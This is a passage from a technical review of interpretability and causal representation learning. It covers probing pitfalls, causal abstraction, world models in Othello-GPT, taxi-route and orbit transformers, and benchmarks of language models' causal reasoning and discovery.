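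Correlated variables can give a bad encoder a high score. At the weather stations described earlier, altitude and temperature have a correlation of −0.8. Suppose an encoder outputs two identical features, each equal to altitude minus temperature. Each feature has an absolute correlation of 0.95 with both variables, so the encoder scores 0.95 without separating them. If the variables were independent, it would score 0.71.

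Having many features and few examples also inflates the score. For random features unrelated to the data, it grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(\text{number of features})}{\text{number of examples}}}.$$

With 10,000 features and 100 examples, this gives 0.43 for an encoder that has learned nothing. Pretrained models have thousands of activations per layer, so comparing those activations with a small labelled dataset carries the same risk.

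Other scores have different flaws. One that checks whether each feature helps predict only a single variable gave a perfect result to an encoder that had lost nine of ten variables. The share of variation that a linear readout recovers was more reliable, but it can't distinguish separate features from mixtures of them. None of the scores can always distinguish a lost variable from a redundant one. In an electrical circuit, for example, temperature and current can determine resistance and voltage, so an encoder that keeps only temperature and current has lost no information.

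### Deleting what the probe found

A model may also make little use of a quantity that a probe can read, as LLaVA-OneVision-S did with the fifth leg in Vo and colleagues' test.

To find out whether a model uses a quantity, researchers often delete the direction $\hat w$ that the probe reads,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w,$$

and check whether the model gets worse at its task. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this can leave the information in place. Suppose a network stores a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe reads $y$ perfectly. If later layers use the first copy, the model fails even though the information is still there. If they use the second, the model does not change, which wrongly suggests that it never needed $y$.

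Jiang found both patterns in trained networks. In small networks that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the deletion removed close to a third of the accuracy, but refitted probes read the depth as well as before. A pretrained network fine-tuned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones lost only 0.02% of its accuracy after the deletion, but lost almost all its accuracy when Jiang removed every direction from which a linear probe could read the answer.

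A better test therefore deletes directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this deletion removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy, while random deletions removed less than 3%. A copy of the information stored in a non-linear form could still survive.

### Causal abstraction

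Deleting information from a model can show that the model needs it, but not how the model uses it. Causal abstraction tests a more specific hypothesis by checking whether changing an internal variable changes the output as a proposed causal model, here an algorithm, predicts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a puzzle about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if both pairs differ. The proposed algorithm first decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. A small network can solve the puzzle for objects coded as 0 or 1. Its first layer computes the difference within each pair, $a = |x_1 - x_2|$ and $b = |x_3 - x_4|$, and its output is

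$$y = \max\bigl(0,\; |a-b| - 0.99(a+b)\bigr),$$

where zero means "yes" and anything above zero means "no".

For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second differs. The network has $a=0$ and $b=1$, so $y=0.01$ and the answer is "no". The researcher then runs another input whose first pair differs and copies $a=1$ from that run into the original one. Under the algorithm, the answer should change to "yes", because both pairs count as different. The network also answers "yes", since $a=b=1$ gives $y=0$. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. They repeat it for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

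Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that the same algorithm fitted a trained network only after researchers rotated a layer's activations into new coordinates. A training procedure searches for the mapping between the activations and the algorithm's variables.

### Mappings that fit anything

That search can succeed too easily. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can still produce every output. A flexible enough mapping can, in effect, recover both inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer and set new activations that produce it.

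Their experiments went beyond the theorem and tested language models on completing sentences, such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. Models with random weights could not do this task, but with a flexible mapping they still matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of swaps.

One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations or other linear maps. In the same experiments, the success of linear maps followed the model's performance during training much more closely than the success of more complex maps did. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite evidence that some do not.

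Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that every alignment explains a network's behaviour. In their view, a good explanation should predict what the network does with new inputs. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing two judgments of sameness, the child should also manage it with arrows. The flexible mappings can fail such tests. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found low agreement when the test sentences used names absent from the mapping's training data. This is a strong reply to the theorem, which does not cover unseen inputs.

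Linear mappings can still mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but ignores it when choosing between "is" and "are". Let $g$ be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let the model choose "is" when another activation, $n$, is positive. Both words are singular, so $n=1$ for each. A researcher uses the linear mapping

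$$(g, n) \mapsto (g,\; n+g),$$

which turns "man" into (−1, 0) and "woman" into (1, 2). Copying the first number from "woman" to "man" gives (1, 0). Converting back gives $g=1$ and $n=-1$, so the model now chooses "are". Gender appears to control the verb, but only because the mapping connected them.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a false link between gender and verbs in a real language model, using a restricted kind of linear map. They found another in Llama-3.1-8B for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The mapping controlled the answer on held-out sums, yet deleting the two dimensions it used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that ordinary addition does not depend on those dimensions, but the model may still use a carry, because a copy could remain elsewhere, as in Jiang's example.

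### Two meanings of "causal"

Even a faithful alignment supports only a claim about the network. Interpretability researchers usually call an activation causal if changing it changes the output, whereas in causal representation learning, a causal variable is part of the process that produced the data. An activation for grass may cause a network to output "cow", although grass does not turn an animal into a cow. An activation may also represent a real cause, such as the animal's species, without affecting the output.

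Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, define separate variables for the factors that generated the data and the concepts a researcher finds in the activations. Their theorem gives conditions under which edits to a concept keep their meaning across equivalent representations. If a concept occupies a block of several activations, edits to the whole block keep their meaning. The theorem does not require the concept to match anything in the world.

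To connect a model's variable to the world, a researcher has to act on the world and decide beforehand which intervention that action counts as. Suppose someone believes that temperature causes altitude, but warming weather stations with heaters doesn't change their altitude. They could reply that the heaters must have interfered with altitude too, so the test didn't intervene on temperature alone. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) proves that if an action counts as an intervention only when its result fits the model's own definition of that intervention, every causal model that matches the observations passes every test.

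### A ladder of evidence

These tests support claims of increasing strength about a variable inside a model:

| Step | Evidence needed | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe predicts the variable on held-out data and beats the controls | The probe may read something correlated with it |
| Robustly decodable | The same probe, without refitting, works when the usual correlations change | The model may ignore the variable |
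| Used | Editing the variable changes the output as predicted, and removing it does more damage than random deletions | The variable may not follow its supposed counterpart in the world |
| Changes correctly under interventions on the world | The variable and the model's predictions respond correctly when someone changes the world | Untested interventions may give other results |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues used Pearl's three levels to compare the wording of 186 claims about the insides of models, drawn from 50 papers, with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed, as when a paper used a probe and wrote that a model "encodes" a concept. This was a pilot study, and such verbs are often loose convention. The researchers also note that a successful edit shows one way to produce a behaviour, which may not be the way the model normally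 produces it.

Pearl's middle level covers both edits to activations and changes to the world. The ladder above lists them separately because a feature can respond correctly to the first and not the second. At the weather stations, altitude $A$ contributes $-0.8A$ to the temperature $T$, and the weather contributes the rest. Suppose a model has a feature equal to $-0.8A$ and uses it to answer every question about temperature. The feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the true temperature and works equally well at new stations with unfamiliar altitudes. Editing it changes the model's answers about temperature as expected. But if heaters set $T$ to 1 at every station, the feature's average stays at 0 because the heaters don't change altitude.

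A model could pass the heater test just by reading a thermometer in the new pictures. To test whether it represents the causal relation, the researcher must show it pictures taken before the heating and have it predict what will happen. It should predict that temperature will rise and altitude will stay the same.

Setting a temperature feature to 1 inside the model can't replace this question. If the model's estimate of altitude then fell to −0.8, the model might wrongly predict that heaters lower a station's altitude, or it might have treated the edit as an observation that the station is warm, in which case −0.8 is the correct estimate.

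## World variables and surface regularities inside language models

Researchers can apply these tests most strictly when they know the true state of the world at every step, as in a board game. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which a list of past moves does not show directly.

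### A board inside a network trained on moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game from a list of the squares played so far, without giving it the board or the rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version, 5.17% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

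They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. In the version trained on random games, a non-linear probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes were always wrong on at least 20% of squares.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Let $m$ be +1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let $t$ be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The colour is then

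$$c = m \times t,$$

and a linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ but can't multiply them. About half the squares are filled on average, so a probe that identified the filled squares and guessed their colours would be right about 75% of the time, which is roughly what the linear probes scored. When Nanda and colleagues asked for "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, a linear probe reached 99.6%.

Both groups also edited the network's representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. Nanda and colleagues got similar results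 just by adding the probe's direction to the activations at each layer. The board is therefore a variable that the network uses, which is the third step on the ladder of evidence.

### One rule or many

A network could correctly compute the state of an Othello board with one general rule for flipping discs or with many narrow rules. An ordinary program would update the board after every move, but an eight-layer transformer has too few layers to perform as many as 60 updates in sequence.

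In 2024, a team tracing individual neurons in Othello-GPT found one that implements a specific rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and when it is wrong, later layers correct it. Other neurons respond to patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. For about 75% of the 1,036 patterns in the game, the team found a neuron that almost perfectly detected either that pattern alone or a group of patterns for the same move that included it. Their best guess was that the network combines many independent rules, although they could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

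Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of more than one method. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. Near the end, when most squares are full, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. But edits to the network's internal board still changed its predictions correctly in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network was still using that board.

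This is a mixed result for the claim that pretraining replaces causal representation learning. Prediction alone produced the right variables, but the mechanism connecting them seems to be split into separate rules for particular squares. Schölkopf and colleagues hoped for modules that a learner could reuse when conditions change. Unlike a single flipping rule, a rule about A4 would not carry over to a larger board.

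### Places and dates in Llama 2

Language models learn from text about a much larger world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people, artworks and news events through the Llama 2 models and fitted linear probes to the activations. The table shows how much of the variation in location or date the probes explained:

| Names | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
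|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 88.1% | 91.1% |
| Places in the United States | 79.9% | 86.4% |
| Places in New York City | 21.9% | 35.9% |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 78.8% | 88.5% |
| News headlines, by publication date | 56.4% | 74.6% |

Larger models did better on every set, and non-linear probes added little. However, the probe itself may have learned some of the geography. If the model recorded only which country each place is in, a probe trained on coordinates could still produce a good-looking map by learning each country's latitude and longitude and putting every place at the centre of its country.

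Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so 0% is perfect and 50% is chance. For the largest model, this error rose from 7.1% to 16.4% on left-out countries and from 26.2% to 43.3% on left-out New York boroughs, but only from 11.5% to 11.9% when they left out a century of historical figures. By this test, dates can be decoded robustly, world locations only partly, and New York locations barely better than chance. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model had learned the geography.

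There is less evidence that the model uses these quantities. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Gurnee and Tegmark fixed one date-sensitive neuron at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a work was written. This changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book. For places, they switched off single neurons and listed the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most. Many of these were about climate types or ended in "Europe". The list shows that the neurons affect some predictions, but not how much the model relies on an internal map.

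A stronger test would change the model's internal representation of one city's latitude and check whether its predictions about the city's climate and winter daylight changed to match. Joshi and colleagues point out that accurate probes do not guarantee success, because pushing activations along a probe's direction sometimes fails to change behaviour reliably. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves say that coordinates are only an ingredient of a causal world model.

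### Taxi routes and two tests of consistency

A probe can also succeed on a model whose behaviour does not fit any single world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. The true world is a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave the start and destination, then a list of turns such as north or east. They trained one model on shortest paths, another on shortest paths with random changes to the streets' lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

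Checking only whether the next move is legal is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions. The problem shows up only in sequences long enough to fill a column.

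Their two tests therefore use longer continuations. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. For two routes $s_1$ and $s_2$, the boundary $B(s_1,s_2)$ is the set of continuations that the model accepts after $s_1$ but rejects after $s_2$, each cut off at the first turn that the model rejects after $s_2$.

The compression test uses two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination. The streets ahead are the same, so $B(s_1,s_2)$ should be empty, and the score is the share of cases in which it is. The distinction test uses routes that reach different corners or have different destinations, where the true map also gives a boundary. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's boundary that is also in the true one.

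| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds current corner | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Some of the low scores may be unfair. A model trained on shortest paths should give a very low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, because no driver in its data makes such turns. The distinction test counts this as an error about the map. With simulated traffic, the streets a driver has avoided are also evidence about which ones are slow, so a good predictor might reasonably treat two routes to the same corner differently. Neither point explains the low compression score in the first row. The shortest way onward from a corner doesn't depend on how the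 driver got there, yet the model was consistent in only 10% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes, using true streets wherever possible. Even the random-walk model's map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Random errors don't explain this, because routes from the true map produced a much more accurate drawing even with errors added at the same rate.

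They then introduced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue. This is an intervention on the world, like a closed street, so it tests the top step of the ladder. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
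| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Position could be decoded from the shortest-path model, but the model failed after interventions. The random-walk model handled most of them, even though its map was faulty. It was larger and had about 30 times as many training routes, but its size doesn't explain the difference, because the model trained with simulated traffic was just as large and succeeded only 52% of the time at a 1% chance of detours. The kind of route probably matters more, because random walks show what happens after turns that no driver who knows the way would make.

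Othello shows the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to Li and colleagues' two networks and forced unexpected moves on them. The network trained on random games continued the games almost perfectly, so it also passes a test at the highest level. The network trained on championship games failed immediately, but it had also been trained on far fewer games.

### Orbits and Newton's law

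Physics offers a harder case, because the same orbits fit more than one description. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts orbits also learns the gravitational force behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in systems that were not in the training data.

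Their inductive-bias probe tests how the model learns something new, rather than reading its activations. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a candidate world model, which defines the state behind each input (the board in Othello, or the positions, velocities and masses in a solar system).
2. Make many small datasets in which the answer depends only on that state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
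4. Compare the copies' answers on new inputs.

If pretraining has taught the model to organise inputs by state, each copy should give the same answer to two inputs with the same state, and often different answers to inputs with different states. The orbit model did not reliably follow this pattern, as its answers could differ when the states were similar and be similar when the states were very different.

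Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1% of the true force vectors in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search found Newton's law every time when they applied it to a simple predictor that received the true states.

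That comparison favours the simple predictor, because a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, while the force is proportional to the mass. The orbit model therefore could not infer the mass from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also pretrained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and it too failed to recover the law. The failure on our own solar system is the hardest to dismiss, because in that test they scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was one, which removes the mass entirely.

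### Whether the adaptation test is fair

The same probe gives a puzzling result on Othello. Vafa and colleagues compared a pretrained transformer with one that learned the new tasks from scratch. In the first two rows, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Test | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same answer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Different boards, different answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
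| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Which half of the board has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |

Pretraining lowered the second score but greatly improved accuracy on real questions about the board. The probe's design may explain the difference. Its small datasets give each board a random answer, so boards that differ by one disc can have opposite answers. A network that stores the board square by square will tend to treat such boards alike, which lowers its score even if it has every square right. The same kind of storage suits real questions such as counting discs.

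Vafa and colleagues propose instead that the model groups boards by their legal next moves, which is all that next-move prediction requires. Boards with the same legal moves did get more similar answers than other boards, although they are probably also more alike in other ways. When they fine-tuned another type of network to output the board, its incorrect boards often had exactly the right legal moves.

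### Kepler's ellipse or Newton's force

Another objection, from Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) in *From Kepler to Newton*, is that the way the orbit model represented positions made the force hard to learn. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens with random starting values, so the model had to learn from data which positions were close together. A linear probe on the trained tokens recovered only 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and without accurate distances a model can't compute $1/r^2$. In tests on a simpler wave-like motion, more training data helped up to a point and a smaller vocabulary helped a great deal, but giving each token more dimensions did not help. A larger model alone may therefore not solve the problem.

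Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, with noise added to past positions so that errors would not build up. What a linear probe could read depended on how many past positions the network saw:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |

The network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it when given a long history of positions. This is harder with only two positions, and the force can then be read from the network. The ellipse-fitting networks also predicted future positions better, so lowering prediction error favours Kepler's description over Newton's. Liu and colleagues had to build in the assumption that the next state depends only on the recent past, a general assumption about mechanisms of the kind that CRL uses.

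The 99.9% is weaker evidence than it looks. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's acceleration is approximately

$$\frac{r_{t+1} - 2r_t + r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2},$$

where $r_t$ is its position at step $t$. In these simulations, force and acceleration differ only by a constant. If a network predicts the next position accurately and its activations also retain the last two, a linear probe can calculate the force from these three positions, whether or not the network ever did. The force is thus decodable, but the probe results do not show that the network uses it.

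An intervention could distinguish a network that computes forces from one that fits an ellipse to past positions. If a collision knocks a planet onto a new path, the force-based network can predict the next position from two positions after the collision. At that point, an ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would still be based mostly on the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would do better in unfamiliar situations like this.

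The training data may matter more than any of these design choices. A model trained only on undisturbed orbits can predict them all using ellipses, without representing a force. Newton's law also covers falling objects and tides, but the data included neither. The orbit study therefore shows that a model can predict accurately in a narrow domain without learning the mechanism, but it is weaker evidence about models trained on many kinds of physical events.

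### Tests on larger pretrained models

Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of the force test to three large models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of those positions, and had to predict the force at the others. Most predictions were poor. The models' training text certainly included Newton's law, so the result suggests they did not apply it. However, the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and the models had to write out hundreds of values without fine-tuning. The experiment does not distinguish a failure to recognise the law from a failure to carry out the arithmetic.

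The taxi study included a similar test with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 found the right seating every time the clues fully determined it. In the compression test, two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, so a model should have accepted the same further statements after both. GPT-4 was consistent in 21% of cases, and the best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, in 53%. Judging what is still possible from partial clues is harder than finding a fully determined seating, so some of these failures may be reasoning errors rather than signs of an incoherent world model.

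Both tests on large models measured only the models' answers, so the activations could still encode the seats or the force, as those of LLaVA-OneVision-S encoded the fifth leg. To find out, researchers would have to edit those variables inside the large models, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board.

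## How language models answer causal questions

When a large language model correctly answers a plain-language question about an intervention, it may have recalled a causal fact, derived the effect from a graph and numbers in the question, or found the causal structure in new data.

| Ability | Example question |
|---|---|
| Recall | Does altitude affect temperature, or does temperature affect altitude? |
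| Derivation | Sunshine affects both who wears shorts and who buys ice cream. The sun shines on half of all days. On sunny days 90% of people buy ice cream, and on other days 25% do. What share would buy it if everyone had to wear shorts? |
| Discovery | Here are ten controls with meaningless names and a dial. Which controls move the dial directly? |

The answer to the altitude question is in any geography textbook. A reader can work out the answer to the ice cream question, 57.5%, from the question itself. Answering the question about the controls requires data, and usually experiments.

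### Recalled facts and causal parrots

In 2023, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues gave language models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. GPT-4 was right on 97% of the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a standard benchmark, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method. The earlier methods used measurements of the variables rather than their names.

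GPT-4 may have read the answers, because such collections are online. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), including Amit Sharma, who had also worked on the 2023 study, tested for this in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*. They gave models such as GPT-4 only the name of a widely used causal graph from the 1990s and asked for its variables. The lists were perfect for three of the six graphs, and general knowledge of medicine could hardly have produced them. The models scored zero on four graphs published after the training data ended.

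They also asked for the causal links themselves and scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when a model lists every true link and no false ones. A method based on a language model scored 0.93 on an old graph about lung disease but 0.54 on a recent one about Alzheimer's disease. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because the five experts who made the Alzheimer's graph disagreed about many links. Combining the model's answers with a statistical method raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67, so the recalled knowledge was still useful.

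Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models answer causal questions only by recall. Observations alone generally don't determine what an intervention would do, but the paper points out that text can state the missing causal facts. For example, countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes. A table of those figures doesn't show whether chocolate helps, but a sentence stating that wealth explains both answers the question. A language model that has learned to predict that sentence can repeat it to correctly answer a question about handing out chocolate. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model gives a correct causal answer, it saw the fact in training and repeating it lowered the training loss. Since the model learns false statements in the same way, it will sometimes repeat those too.

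Zečević and colleagues concede that most of this conjecture is nearly untestable, because nobody can trace which sentences produced which answers. Their own experiments count against the strong version. They asked questions like "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten letters. GPT-3 got 45% right, but 100% once the prompt included a few worked examples with other letters. GPT-4 got 100% without any examples. They note that GPT-4 may have seen these questions in training, but GPT-3 had not. With the worked examples, GPT-3 was applying a pattern of inference to new letters, which is more than repeating a fact.

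### Deriving an effect from a graph and numbers

CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, tests derivation. A program picks a causal graph, fills in probabilities, computes the answer to an observational, interventional or counterfactual question, and turns it all into a short story with a yes-or-no question. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes the original 10,000 questions as highly challenging for language models. They no longer are. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the same program:

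| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |
| Random forest on surface features | 86.8% | |

The last row is the problem because a random forest is a simple classifier, and it used only features such as the question's length, certain phrases and a few of the probabilities. Many CLadder questions about a treatment's effect give the outcome's probability with and without the treatment, and which probability is larger nearly always determines the answer. Comparing probabilities this way would fail on the ice cream question, because people in shorts buy more ice cream even though the shorts have no effect.

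Clarke and colleagues then deleted facts needed to derive the correct answers to CLadder questions. Removing the background and the causal graph lowered the scores of five leading models by 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing one or all of the probabilities makes the answer impossible to compute, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In another test, deleting the word "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on one question from 100% to about 0% over 100 repetitions. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models were probably trained on CLadder questions and learned their surface patterns.

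This is convincing about the benchmark but less so about the models. A model that can guess an answer without the numbers may still calculate when it has them. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score by 15 points, even though its exposure to CLadder in training was presumably the same with or without reasoning. In one group of questions, the correct answer depends only on whether the question contains a "not". The random forest got all of these right, while GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got 70%, which would be odd if it had learned CLadder's patterns.

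The same models scored between 49% and 52% on CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactuals, when asked for a one-word answer. Clarke and colleagues take this as a failure to generalise. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored almost the same, while the random forest reached 79%. Scores this uniform may reflect the prompt or the test more than the models' abilities.

### From correlations to causes

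*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark of more than 200,000 items. Each item lists which variables are correlated and asks whether a causal claim follows, without using a story or numbers. Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. If no other variables are involved, C must be an effect of both, because A and B would also be correlated if C caused both or lay on a causal chain between them. If A and B are correlated, several causal structures are possible.

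Language models from 2023 did badly on Corr2Cause. GPT-4's F1 score was 29 out of 100, according to *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026). Training on Corr2Cause items helped, but *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reports that the trained models failed when researchers renamed the variables or paraphrased the text, so they had learned neither causal facts nor a general procedure.

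The PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, starts by linking every pair of variables and then deletes the link between any pair that is independent, either on its own or once other variables are held fixed. It then directs the remaining links by arguments like the one about C. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) asked models for one step at a time. All five models they tried improved, and the gains held when the variables were renamed or the problems paraphrased. These models could carry out the steps but did not combine them unprompted. Later work, such as *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), used a similar breakdown with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps without being asked.

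### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A model trained only on records can also learn to run experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to imitate an expert. Each recorded game had five variables, A to E, linked by a new causal graph. The expert set each variable in turn and saw what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention.

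In every training game, D had no direct or indirect effect on E. In the test games, D was the main influence on E, and the agent had to run the experiments itself. It still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices also matched the best strategy more often than four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest E or going by correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent learned to experiment once on each of those five, including in combinations missing from its training data.

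The agent could not have recalled that D affects E, because its training data showed only the opposite. Instead, it learned a way to find out which variables affect others. This works because the expert starts each game without knowing the causal graph, and the recorded games include every step by which it learns the graph. In Ortega and colleagues' two-box game, by contrast, the expert already knew where the prize was, and the recorded games did not include that information.

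Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. Chinchilla had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The prompt gave four examples covering two of these properties, and Chinchilla succeeded on the third, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues answer the parrot argument in the same way as Butkus and Kriegeskorte, by pointing out that text includes the results of experiments. Lampinen and colleagues used small causal graphs with few possible experiments, and they expect models that also train on their own actions to be more robust.

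### What tools and interaction add

Interactive training exposes a model to the results of its own actions, including mistakes that no expert would make. Tools let it run a calculation instead of estimating the answer, and experiments supply facts that no training text contains. Current models have had this training and can use tools, so researchers now directly test whether they can discover causal relationships.

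*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to find the direct causes of an outcome by buying observations or experiments on a fixed budget. The variables have random names, so recalled facts don't help. Suppose X affects the outcome only through Y. An experiment that changes X alone will still change the outcome, which makes X look like a direct cause. If a controlled experiment holds Y fixed while changing X, the effect disappears.

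When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of controlled experiments, it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases, compared with 9 when the experiments were uncontrolled. It rarely ran a controlled experiment when it had to gather its own evidence. A budget 125 times larger raised its success from 17% to 78%, mostly because it tested more variables rather than testing them better. A small set of statistical functions did at least as well on the smallest budget, since every variable in this test is visible and observations that use little of the budget are enough if analysed properly. Across 13 models, Liu and colleagues trace 94.5% of errors to missing or inadequate evidence and few to misreading it.

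GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and was right every time in one comparison. Three other models also ran them when given a written five-step procedure, but their success rates were 87%, 73% and 40%. Following a procedure exactly is enough for this task, since a fixed script that screens the variables and runs one controlled test on each found the right causes in 299 of 300 trials.

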